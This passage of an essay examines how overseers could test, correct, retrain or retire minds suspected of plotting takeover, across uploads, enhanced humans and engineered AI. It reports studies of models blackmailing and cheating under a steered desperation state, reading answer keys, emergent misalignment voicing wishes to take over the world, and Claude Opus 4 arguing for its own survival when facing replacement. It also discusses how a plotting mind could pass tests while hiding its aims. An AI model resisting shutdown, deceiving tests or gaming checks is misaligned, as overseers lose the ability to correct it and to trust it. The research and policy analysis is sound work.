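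This answers the argument from competition well, but the argument from takeover less well. If an unaligned emulation could kill everyone, some harsh treatment might be justified, and the emulations themselves might benefit from it. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Carl Shulman has argued on a podcast that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. But a company that could decline to build Emma can't use the danger she poses to excuse harsh treatment. That defence is much more plausible for an overseer who has to deal with an upload somebody else made.

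Bradley and Saad say that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however comfortable the prison, but governments lawfully quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, rely on quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention to argue that American law could restrain an AI system for public safety even if it recognised that system as a natural person with a right to go on existing. They would require periodic or continual review of whether the system was still dangerous. Such confinement might be defensible for an upload, but a patient in quarantine knows where they are and can ask for a review. Emma couldn't ask for one during most of her captivity because she didn't know she was a captive.

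### Making Emma welcome it

OpenMind might try to give Emma values that make her glad of her treatment. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends something similar. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to any specification, and argues that it is permissible to make people who want above all else to serve us.

A harder case is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. Its designers gave it an overwhelming desire to dive into the sun and send back data as it dissolves. Sun Probe knows they made it this way and is delighted. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and its designers would have done wrong for that reason.

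Bradley and Saad use this against OpenMind, because many copies of Emma exist only to test her alignment. They also doubt the comparison with Petersen's machine. The machine produces finished people, but OpenMind has to build up Emma's values through a long training process, and the wrongs happen during that process. Consent has the same problem, since Emma would have to agree to her training before it had made her someone who would agree. Her consent would also have to be informed, but the tests depend on keeping her ignorant.

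Schwitzgebel has since made a broader case against contented servants. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, aligned if its goals match human goals, and a person if its moral standing is similar to a human being's. He argues that persons generally shouldn't be designed to be safe or aligned, because a person with proper self-respect may harm others when their own interests warrant it and won't always adopt other people's goals. He illustrates the problem with Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard looking back happily on years of service.

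If Schwitzgebel is right, the problem is the aim of alignment, and better methods wouldn't solve it. But his definition of safety is demanding. Most people accept police, courts and prison without losing their self-respect, and an overseer might settle for a mind that accepted similar limits. Such a mind would be much less corrigible than AI developers want, because it could still refuse to let anyone rewrite its values.

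The philosopher Pruss (2026) goes further and objects to making digital persons at all. He argues, following Kant, that people make artefacts to serve their own purposes, so anyone who makes a person treats that person as a mere means. In his view this holds even if the purpose is to let the person live freely, because nobody has the right to set a purpose for someone else's life. Parents also have purposes when they have children, so Pruss needs a further difference between children and artefacts. He proposes that the designer of a digital person decides its basic purposes. That applies fully to engineered AI but much less to a faithful upload, whose purposes come from the scientist. It would begin to apply to the upload once somebody edited those purposes.

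### The same treatment for engineered AI

Bradley and Saad's next example is Antony, an AI system in 2030 of the kind that might follow from today's models. He matches or exceeds people at almost every mental task, can see, hear and touch, and keeps learning from experience. He also has several features that leading theories associate with consciousness, including a hub that gathers information from specialised parts of the system and broadcasts it to the rest. Bradley and Saad say that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests would mean her treatment needs justification. They think Antony passes any reasonable threshold, so they don't need to prove that he has interests.

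If Antony does have interests, they expect that aligning him would involve destroying, deceiving, brainwashing, confining and stunting him. His mind is less like a human's than an upload's is, so it is less certain that he can suffer, and testing him is easier to defend. Testing him may not be less harmful, though, because if he can suffer, he is more likely to be harmed in ways unfamiliar to humans. An overseer knows that a staged bereavement will hurt an upload of the scientist, but doesn't know as well what would hurt Antony.

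The ten wrongs also fall unequally on uploads and engineered AIs in other ways. The scientist's upload would remember a home, a career and a private life, so confinement and surveillance would take away things it already had. It would also start with values the scientist had formed over decades, and the first adjustment would override some of them. An engineered AI's training starts from random numbers, so at first there is nobody to brainwash. There might be somebody later in training, but no one knows how to tell when. Emma falls between the two because she is made from human brains but has to be trained before she is anyone in particular.

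Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a tax for cases where a system's moral status is in doubt. The government would multiply the strength of the system's apparent signs of moral status by how badly its developer would be treating it if those signs were genuine. A developer who ran Emma's programme on an emulation would pay far more than one who ran it on a spam filter. They note that legal protection could give AI systems a reason to acquire the signs without having moral status, and a tax would give developers a reason to train the signs away.

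### Safety and welfare in today's models

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and welfare may conflict, because the practices safety researchers recommend would often be ethically troubling if models had interests. They recommend looking for work that serves both aims. In *AI Welfare Risks*, also published in 2025, Adrià Moret argues that restricting the behaviour of near-future AI systems could harm them, and so could training them with reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions over others.

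Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply that welfare is also a safety issue. They define functional welfare as the ways a model acts as if it were faring well or badly, depending on how it represents its progress towards its goals, and leave open whether it feels anything. They cite Anthropic's experiment with the desperation pattern, in which blackmail rose from 22% to 72% and cheating on tasks from 5% to 70%, although the model's goals and information had not changed. In another experiment, strengthening a pattern associated with pain led models that had almost never harmed the user to do so in 25% to 75% of trials, while an equally strong pattern for fear had no such effect.

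Those experiments altered the models' internal activity directly, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that naturally arising states are weaker. They therefore also tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by telling it that its answers were wrong. It showed more frustration on several measures and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the trained and untrained models had identical conversation histories. Using identical histories helps rule out the possibility that training only taught the model to sound calmer.

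If distress makes a mind more dangerous, an overseer has a selfish reason to reduce it, and doing so also benefits the mind. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey thought this was the only realistic way to get AI systems protected, because people are unlikely to accept burdensome protections for them without gaining something themselves. But Jhaveri and colleagues also recommend that developers test models after a history of failure, because a model that has never failed shows only one of the states it may be in after release. OpenMind subjected Emma to bereavement for much the same reason. Overseers and minds can therefore share an interest in reducing distress during training, but their interests still conflict over tests that deliberately cause it.

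Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, found a conflict in training too. They wrote three sets of principles and used each to train language models. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, with its own projects and a sense of its own worth. Another, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, described an agent whose goals come from human authorities. The third was a general instruction to be helpful and harmless. For each set, another model criticised and rewrote answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained on the rewritten answers.

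The more models were trained to be virtuous, the more they endorsed and displayed traits that would be dangerous in a superintelligence, such as wanting freedom from human monitoring. The subordinate models were the least dangerous in this respect, but they were also the easiest to misuse, and did worse than the others on tests of whether a model will help with weapons, crime or misinformation. The virtuous models did especially well on those tests. The first result follows partly from the set-up, because a model trained to value its independence will score higher on a test that counts a desire for independence as a risk. The subordinate models' susceptibility to misuse is harder to attribute to the set-up, since an agent that defers to people will also defer to bad ones.

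The study tested language models, so it is only indirect evidence about uploads. But a faithful copy of an adult would already have most of what the virtuous models learned, including a sense of its own worth and an expectation that people will give reasons before interfering with it. An overseer who wanted the lower risk of the subordinate models would have to train those traits out of an existing person.

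### Testing without deception

An overseer might decide, or a legislature might require, that nobody deceive an upload. Several kinds of test would survive:

- The overseer could openly examine the upload's abilities, though it might hold back on purpose.
- Testers could tell it who they were and then try to bribe, provoke or persuade it.
- The overseer could ask what it would do in various situations and, with its knowledge, record its neurons while it answered.
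- It could do real work with small stakes, such as managing a modest budget, and the overseer could check the accounts.

None of these tests would show how the upload behaves when it believes that nobody is watching and that it could gain a great deal. A patient upload with a plan would pass up the chance to misuse a modest budget. An honest overseer would therefore learn least about how the upload would act when a suspected plot could succeed.

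The overseer would also lose the ability to look for rare behaviour. Suppose an upload would seize power in one out of every 100,000 opportunities. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, the overseer would need to stage about 300,000 opportunities. The upload would have to believe each one was real and forget it before the next. If each took a day, a thousand copies running a hundred times faster than a brain could finish in three calendar days, and together they would have lived through about 820 years and forgotten them. Testing this thorough is possible only with a mind that someone can copy and reset, and it requires deceiving the upload and erasing its memories on a large scale.

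A compromise is to tell the upload in advance that some situations will be staged, without saying which, as many companies do when they send employees fake phishing emails. This is more honest than OpenMind's method, and an upload that could never be sure whether a situation was staged would have a reason to behave well every time. But the overseer would then learn only that the upload was careful, not what it wanted. Bradley and Saad treat even this lasting uncertainty as part of the problem of deception. Unlike Emma, the scientist could at least agree to such tests before the scan.

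In the case of the suspected plot, the engineered AI's developer would probably start by setting a trap. It could offer the AI a stolen password to a data centre, run the scenario 300,000 times with small changes, and count how often the AI used the password. Any use would be strong evidence against the AI, but a perfect record might mean only that it had recognised the trap. Technicians could run the same test on the scientist's upload. Tennessee law treats the upload as software, so it would have no rights of its own to prevent this, and the objection would be almost entirely moral.

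Police could also send an undercover officer to offer the enhanced person the password. American courts allow such stings, within limits on entrapment. But the police couldn't erase the suspect's memory and try again, and after one clumsy attempt the suspect would be on guard. Even ten perfect stings would have only a one in 10,000 chance of exposing a tendency that appears once in 100,000 opportunities.

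## Correcting the values of a person

An overseer who finds that a mind wants to seize control can try to change what it wants. Developers already do this to engineered AI by training it further, though they can't yet predict all the side effects. Nobody has a comparable method for a living person, and American law rarely lets the state force drugs on someone who isn't ill.

### Retraining a model

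Developers usually correct a finished model by fine-tuning it. They collect a few thousand prompts, each paired with the answer they want. A program compares the model's output with that answer, calculates which way to move each weight to bring the two closer, and moves the weights slightly. It repeats this with more examples. The job may take only hours, and developers can keep the old weights in case the new ones turn out worse.

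The developers choose the examples, but the model may learn more from them than they intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that when the model was asked about things unrelated to programming, it gave answers that expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also saw it in DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave two versions of the model the start of a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted. The version trained on secure code completed the sentence by ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

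Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models they tried became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Those two each have more than 200 billion weights. If larger models are more prone to the problem, that is a bad sign for correcting a superintelligence this way, but thirteen models is a small sample.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early is a partial remedy. The models mostly learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more widely, so a developer could often stop in between. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the skill by the eighth of forty steps and still misbehaved no more than the version trained on secure code. In the seven runs where the wider misbehaviour arose, stopping before it appeared kept at least 90% of the skill in five, and 75% and 87% in the other two. But a developer has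 to detect the misbehaviour to know when to stop, which would be hard with a model that hides it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on thirteen sets of harmful training data, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall score often misbehaved in quite different ways, so an overseer can learn little from a single score about what has gone wrong. For twelve of the data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost no misbehaviour. This is reassuring, because an overseer correcting a suspect AI would use good answers, but other researchers have caused broad misalignment with examples that each look harmless, such as statements of taste in art.

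Nobody knows for certain why this happens. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations: training may strengthen a bad character that the model can already play, the model may pick up the intentions that the data implies, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. They report that existing remedies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Some only hide it, so a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

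Researchers have also tried to repair misaligned models by adjusting their internal features. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), strengthening a feature linked to the model's role as an assistant cut a Llama model's misaligned answers on one test from 23% to under 2%. The obvious repair, suppressing the features that most strongly produce the misbehaviour, did not work across subjects in two of the model families.

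A repair can also fix one trait and leave others broken. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46% to between 75% and 79%, above the 56% it scored before the fine-tuning. However, it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. An overseer who checked only for honesty would have concluded that the repair had fully worked.

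There is some doubt about how deep these changes go in either direction. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a handful of good examples could realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. If an aim is that easy to add and remove, a developer can readily correct it, but someone who steals the weights can just as readily undo the correction.

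If the suspected plotter is an engineered AI, its developer could fine-tune it on examples of an assistant turning down chances to gain power. The odd messages would probably stop, but the developer would still have to check whether the plan had gone too, using the same imperfect tests and interpretability tools that raised the suspicion. However, the developer would still have the old weights, so it could compare the two versions and try again as often as necessary.

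### Changing a living person's aims

An enhanced person has no earlier weights to restore, and the available methods of correcting their values are much less precise than those for AI. Persuasion is the only one that can target a particular aim, such as a plan to take over a country, but it is also the only one that leaves the person free to disagree, and a suspect with an IQ of 205 might well win the argument.

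Drugs can strengthen or weaken general drives. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* mentions that libido-reducing drugs and substitutes for heroin and other opioids are already used to prevent reoffending. Researchers are also investigating whether drugs or brain stimulation could make people less impulsive or more empathetic. Neither change would obviously help with someone plotting to take power. A less impulsive plotter would wait longer for the right moment, and a more empathetic one who believed that humanity needed a wise ruler might become more eager to rule.

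Drugs that act on the brain can change behavior in ways nobody intended. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on about 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took dopamine agonists to help them move. These drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical that the disease depletes. About 17% of the patients taking them had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others.

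In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that 10% to 25% of patients on antipsychotics developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of uncontrollable movements, often of the face, which can be permanent. About a tenth of those cases were severe, or 10 to 25 of every 1,000 patients. Newer antipsychotics cause the disorder less often, but they still treat delusions and agitation rather than opinions.

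Electrical stimulation can target a smaller part of the brain, but it can take over a person's motives instead of correcting them. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain implants, describes a patient who could switch on an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain. The stimulation happened to produce erotic feelings, and she pressed the button so often that she neglected everything else.

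Surgery is the crudest method. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court heard evidence about operations on the amygdala, a small brain structure involved in fear and aggression. Specialists testified that it contained nine to fourteen separate parts, some with competing functions, and that nobody could reliably guess where some of them were. Operations could leave patients placid or make their rages worse. Surgeons' knowledge and instruments have improved greatly since then, and surgeons now use much smaller lesions to treat a few severe illnesses, but no operation removes one ambition and leaves the rest of a person's character unchanged.

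*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that enhanced people could correct their own values better than outsiders could. Developers struggle to align an AI partly because they are less capable than the process they are trying to steer and can't understand what it produces. People have some access to their own motives, and the essay claims that with more intelligence and a better grasp of neuroscience they could notice and reverse drift in their values. It also gives a reason for doubt, which is that many people with depression badly want to enjoy things again and can't make themselves do it.

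Self-correction could help enhanced people who worry about what power might do to them. It's no use against the suspect, who thinks nothing needs correcting. The suspect might even use that control over their own motives to get rid of their last scruples about the plan.

### Forced treatment in American law

If the suspect refuses treatment, the overseer needs legal authority to impose it. American courts have worked out when the state may do this, mostly in cases about antipsychotic drugs.

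Walter Harper went to prison in Washington State in 1976 for robbery. He had a serious mental illness, took antipsychotics willingly for several years, and assaulted two nurses while on parole. When he refused the drugs in 1982, a prison for mentally ill inmates medicated him against his will for about a year. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to do this to a prisoner with a serious mental illness if he is dangerous to himself or others and the drugs are in his medical interest.

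The Court let a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official make the decision instead of a judge, as the prison's policy provided. None of them could be treating the inmate at the time, and the psychiatrist had to agree to the treatment. The inmate could attend the hearing, call witnesses, question the staff and have the help of an adviser who understood psychiatry. The prison had to review the treatment after seven days and report on it every two weeks after that.

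Thirteen years later the justices considered a defendant who had not yet had a trial, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003). Charles Sell was a dentist who had once told doctors that communists had contaminated the gold in his fillings. The government charged him with insurance fraud and later with attempting to murder an FBI agent and a witness. A magistrate found him unfit to stand trial, and he refused the drugs that might have made him fit. The Court set four conditions for forcing drugs on a defendant for this purpose, and said that few cases might meet them. If the enhanced suspect faced charges over the plot, the conditions would apply as follows:

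- **The government must have an important interest at stake.** A trial for a serious crime counts, so a charge of conspiring to seize power would satisfy this condition. Odd messages and purchases without a charge would not, because there would be no trial to hold.
- **The drugs must significantly further that interest.** They must be substantially likely to make the defendant fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that spoil the defence. The suspect already understands the charges at least as well as the prosecutors do, so there is no fitness to restore. A drug strong enough to blunt the suspect's ambitions might also make the trial unfair.
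- **The drugs must be necessary.** Less intrusive treatments must be unlikely to achieve much the same result. No treatment at all is necessary to make this defendant fit for trial. If the real purpose is to stop the plot, the police can arrest the suspect and seize the machines.
- **The drugs must be medically appropriate.** They must be in the patient's best medical interest, given the patient's condition. The suspect is healthy, so there is no condition to treat.

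The government would therefore fail on three of the four conditions. The Supreme Court also told judges to ask first whether they could approve the drugs for another reason, such as the person's dangerousness. The overseer would then have to rely on the Harper rule, which covers dangerousness but still requires a serious mental illness. If the suspect did have one, a court might approve treatment for it, but a lucid suspect might still intend to carry out the plan afterward.

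The cases all concern illness or fitness for trial, and none lets the state treat a sane person for having dangerous opinions. Soviet history is a good reason to keep that limit. Psychiatrists there diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society, and confined and drugged them. A government that could classify a dangerous aim as a disease could do the same to an enhanced person who merely disagreed with it.

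In some exceptional cases, American law requires sane offenders to take a drug. Since 1996, California has required certain people paroled after repeated sexual crimes against children to take a drug that lowers their sex drive. The requirement applies to a small group of convicted people, and the drug was already on the market and acts on a single drive. If somebody invented a drug that made people lose interest in power, a legislature might try to extend this approach to it, and the courts would have to decide whether stopping a takeover was important enough to override the suspect's right to refuse.

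### Consent in detention

An overseer might avoid all this by persuading the suspect to agree. Michigan's Kaimowitz case concerned a man who had agreed, Louis Smith, whom the court called John Doe. He had confessed at eighteen to murdering and raping a nurse. In 1955 a court committed him without a trial to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Seventeen years later, two doctors planned to compare brain surgery with a hormone-blocking drug as treatments for uncontrollable aggression. They wanted 24 patients but found only Smith suitable for the surgery. He and his parents signed consent forms, and two committees approved.

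Before the doctors could insert the first electrodes, a legal aid lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard about the plan and went to the newspapers and then to court. The state cancelled the experiment, but the judges still ruled on the principle. They held that valid consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a person whom the state holds in a mental hospital against their will can't meet that standard for experimental brain surgery. They reasoned that years in an institution wear away the ability to make decisions, that nobody knew enough about the operation to explain its risks, and that a patient who hopes cooperation will get him out isn't free to refuse.

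The Wayne County Circuit Court added an argument about free speech that matters more for an overseer. The First Amendment protects the expression of ideas, but that protection would be worthless if the state could stop people from having ideas. The judges concluded that it must also protect the power to generate ideas, and that an operation that deadens memory and emotion interferes with that power.

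Ralph Slovenko, a law professor who had served on the committee that approved Smith's consent, describes in *Psychosurgery* how Smith changed his mind. Smith had told a seminar he would want the operation even if he could win his freedom some other way. Once the court had found his detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, he said that he had agreed partly to seem cooperative and improve his chances of getting out, and that after reading about the surgery he no longer wanted it. He was only one man, but his change of mind is good evidence for the judges' view of consent in custody.

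The Kaimowitz ruling came from a county court, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Slovenko points out that it left detained patients free to agree to established treatments. But any procedure that altered an enhanced person's political aims would certainly be experimental, so if a court followed Kaimowitz, the police couldn't offer a jailed suspect freedom in exchange for an operation. Consent that a person gives before enhancement, while still free, raises different questions.

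### Editing an upload

A court in a state that classes software as property would probably not apply the rules on forced treatment to an upload, because those rules protect people. The obstacles to correcting an upload's values would then be mainly technical and moral. Technicians could imitate a drug by changing the numbers that represent the receptors on the upload's simulated neurons, a method Bostrom named emulation modulation in *Superintelligence*. They could confine the effect to one part of the brain, control the dose exactly and stop it instantly.

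Bostrom thinks research on motives would be much easier with uploads than with living volunteers, because researchers could access every part of the brain and run controlled experiments. He leaves open whether anyone could adjust an upload's values precisely enough to keep it safe while it grew into a superintelligence. He also worries that if moral scruples slowed research on uploads' motives but not on their intelligence, somebody might produce a superintelligent upload before anyone had learned to adjust its aims.

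Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014 and 2015, doubted that the method was precise enough to belong with his other proposals. Methods for giving values to an engineered AI aim to rule out subtle errors, because an AI with slightly wrong values might do something terrible in an unusual situation. Drugs are much less precise. Grace asked whether anyone really expected a virtual drug to move a mind from a flawed idea of human happiness to a truer one. She argued that if people understood values well enough to design such a drug, they would probably know how to specify values in general, which would already solve most of the problem.

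Her objection is strong against using the method on an upload that will soon control everything, but weaker if the overseer only wants to make an ordinary upload a little less angry or reckless, which drugs can already do for some people.

Another member of the group thought that brains might be much more fragile than people assume. Brains cope well with ageing, minor injuries and new surroundings because animals have always faced these, but they did not evolve to withstand someone altering a single type of receptor in one small region, or doubling the strength of every tenth connection. Such a change might do great damage to a person's values while leaving speech and memory intact. The writer suggested that Gandhi might have given up pacifism after taking a couple of pills or developing a small tumour. The gamblers with Parkinson's disease support the general point, since their doctors unintentionally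 changed what they wanted without making them any less able to talk or reason.

The commenter on *3. Uploading* expected a copied brain to be better aligned than an unfamiliar neural network because developers could use existing neuroscience and would have full access to the copy. A faithful upload might also need less correction, since it would start with ordinary human concern for other people. But developers already have full access to neural networks, and emergent misalignment shows that this doesn't prevent unwanted changes. For neural networks, they also have an efficient way to calculate how to adjust each weight to get a given result. Nobody has tried this method on anything like a simulated human brain, and if it worked, it could cause the same kind of side effects.

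Researchers could make up for some of this ignorance by trial and error, but they would have to create many copies of the upload to experiment on. Testing ten virtual drugs at ten strengths each, with a separate copy for each test, would take 100 copies. Testing every pair of drugs at every combination of strengths would take 4,500, since there are 45 pairs and 100 combinations for each. If every copy lived for a month so that researchers could see the lasting effects, the 4,500 copies would together live through 375 years, many of them in states that no human has experienced. Researchers would then have no further use for most of the copies. This is close to the programme that Bradley and Saad object to in their story of Emma, whose makers removed her unwanted beliefs by a process they call brainwashing.

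An upload could also run such experiments on itself. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a mind should change a small part of itself at a time and leave an earlier version behind to examine the result, with the power to undo the change. The commenter notes that this works much better if the changed version is honest with the examiner, but an overseer couldn't assume that a plotter would be honest. An earlier version of the plotter might also approve of the plot.

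In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley suggests making correction a condition of power. Uploads that wanted to run faster, copy themselves or raise their own intelligence might have to give up some mental privacy, accept changes that made them more aligned, or live under close supervision by an aligned AI. Uploads that declined these advantages could keep their values. This is much fairer than altering uploads by force, provided that life without the advantages is tolerable. But Dearnaley also warns that thought police and mind control would work far better in a virtual world than in this one. A bad overseer could make a whole population loyal using the same access that a good one would need to correct a plotter.

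### The moral dispute over changing minds

Courts require consent to medical treatment mainly to protect people's bodies. *Crimes Against Minds*, a 2014 article by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, argues that the law should also protect the mind in its own right. It proposes a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation and from severe interference by the state or anyone else (discussed in Douglas and Forsberg 2021). An overseer who secretly gave the suspect a drug that made people more trusting would violate this right even if the drug did no physical harm. The right would suit uploads particularly well, because they have no bodies for the consent rule to protect.

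Bublitz and Merkel distinguish influences that a person takes in and can weigh, such as an argument, from those that act on the brain directly, such as a drug. The distinction also applies to uploads. Any conversation with an upload changes the numbers that make it up, as does an edit, but only the conversation gives the upload a chance to decide that the other person is wrong.

In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) questions whether the state always needs an offender's consent before changing their brain. He suggests that people who commit crimes may make themselves morally liable to some kinds of medical treatment, much as they make themselves liable to prison, which the state imposes without their consent. If someone can lose years of free movement for a crime, it's hard to see why they could never lose the right to refuse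 a mild drug that made another crime less likely. Douglas argues against the objection that the right to bodily integrity is different.

The philosopher Gulzaar Barn (2016) argues in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* that Douglas has to show both that imprisonment without consent is justified and that forcing treatment on someone is not meaningfully different from forcing them into prison. Most people accept the first claim, at least for dangerous offenders, so the dispute is about the second.

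In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) answers Barn and another critic, Elizabeth Shaw. By "neurocorrectives" he means drugs and other direct influences on the brain that the criminal justice system imposes to rehabilitate offenders. In a later book, Douglas defends a right against mental interference, partly by arguing that people own themselves and therefore their minds. This right is compatible with his position on neurocorrectives, because someone can lose part of a right by committing a crime, as prisoners lose part of their right to liberty.

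Unlike prison, however, a change of values may remove a person's wish to complain. A prisoner who thinks the sentence is unjust can say so to a lawyer, a newspaper or a court of appeal. If the state changed the values of the wrong person, or gave the right person the wrong treatment, it would have removed the objections that might have revealed the mistake. The person may also be happy to stay altered, whereas a wrongly imprisoned person wants to get out. This is a strong argument against any treatment that works by changing someone's convictions. It isn't a decisive argument against treatments such as opioid substitutes, which leave a person's opinions alone and which many offenders are glad to have.

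Douglas's argument would also be of little use to an overseer who only suspects a plot. It depends on the person being liable to treatment because they have done something wrong, and the enhanced person in the example has only sent odd messages and bought computing power. Conspiracy is a crime, so a conviction for planning the takeover could make the suspect liable. But by then the plotter would be in custody, and the overseer would have to explain why changing their values was also necessary.

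### When correction replaces the person

If a person's values were changed enough, the original person might no longer exist, so the change would not have corrected them. Some ethicists have proposed a right to psychological continuity to protect people from brain changes that disrupt their identity. It is hard to say how much change is too much.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person survives through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. One day is strongly connected to the next if at least half the usual number of direct links hold between them. By this test, a single edit that replaced most of a person's memories and aims would end that person's existence, but a slow series of edits would not. Suppose technicians rewrote a random 1% of an upload's values each day, so that it always kept 99% of the previous day's values. After a year, fewer than 3%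 of its original values would have escaped rewriting, yet on Parfit's test it would still be the same person. Something has clearly gone wrong even if the person survives, so an overseer has to protect more than survival.

Values may also matter more to identity than other traits. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative diseases how far the patient still seemed the same person. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour early on, reported the greatest change in identity, more than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease. Changes in moral character explained the relatives' answers much better than memory loss did. The study measured how relatives saw the patients, so it doesn't settle whether the patients had literally become other people, but it suggests that the scientist's family might more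 readily accept an upload that had forgotten their holidays than one that had stopped caring about the family.

It is harder to ask whether an engineered AI would survive having its values corrected. A model can play many characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely to appear, so it isn't clear which would have to survive. A model with lasting memories, settled aims and relationships of its own would have more to lose, and its developer would face some of the questions that an upload raises from the start.

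For the scientist's upload, the size of the change matters less than whether the upload could still recognise its own reasons and dispute the result. If technicians found that the plot came from a paranoid fear caused by a simulation error, and removed the fear, the upload could see that its enemies had been imaginary and carry on with its work, much as patients do when they recover from psychosis. If the plot came instead from a considered belief that people govern themselves badly, the technicians would have to suppress the belief, and perhaps the habits of thought that led to it, until the upload stopped reaching the same conclusion. The resulting mind would be safer and might keep the scientist's name and memories, but it could no longer explain why the scientist had disagreed.

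## Pausing, restoring, confining or deleting a mind

If a mind wants to seize control and nobody can correct it, the overseer has to stop it. AI companies routinely stop running their models and publish the dates in advance. Technicians could stop an upload by anything from pausing it for an hour to erasing every copy, and some of these methods would be close to killing. Nobody can pause a living person, so an overseer could stop an enhanced person only by confinement or, in an emergency, by force.

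### Retiring a model

Developers retire old models mainly to save money, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a table for customers, lists six models that the company retired between February and August 2026. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model when withdrawing it and to record its preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more help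 to users who had grown fond of a particular model, and Anthropic took steps to do both. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these promises as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but also wanted some continued access to old models.

One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights was safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it misbehaved when the test left it no others. Keeping the weights gives a model that mainly wants to go on existing less reason to resist a shutdown, because the shutdown can be reversed. But a model that wants a particular result in the world, such as control of a country, may still resist, because it could lose its chance while in storage.

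Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model. Claude Opus 3 had asked for a way to share its "musings", so Anthropic offered it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and it admits that a model's answers in these interviews depend partly on the context and whether the model trusts the company.

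Fiora Starlight (2026) thinks retiring models is itself a mistake. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, she reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says it addresses this aversion partly by training models to view retirement more positively. But training might change what a model says about retirement more than what it would do to avoid it, so a calm answer in an interview is weak evidence that the model would accept a shutdown.

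Users can also make it harder to stop a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after people who had become attached to it protested. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, over more protests. A superintelligence that expected a shutdown could deliberately recruit defenders, which GPT-4o was not trying to do, and its developer might then have to switch off a system that millions of people loved. A model is easier to stop before release, when it has no public to defend it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security work could keep up.

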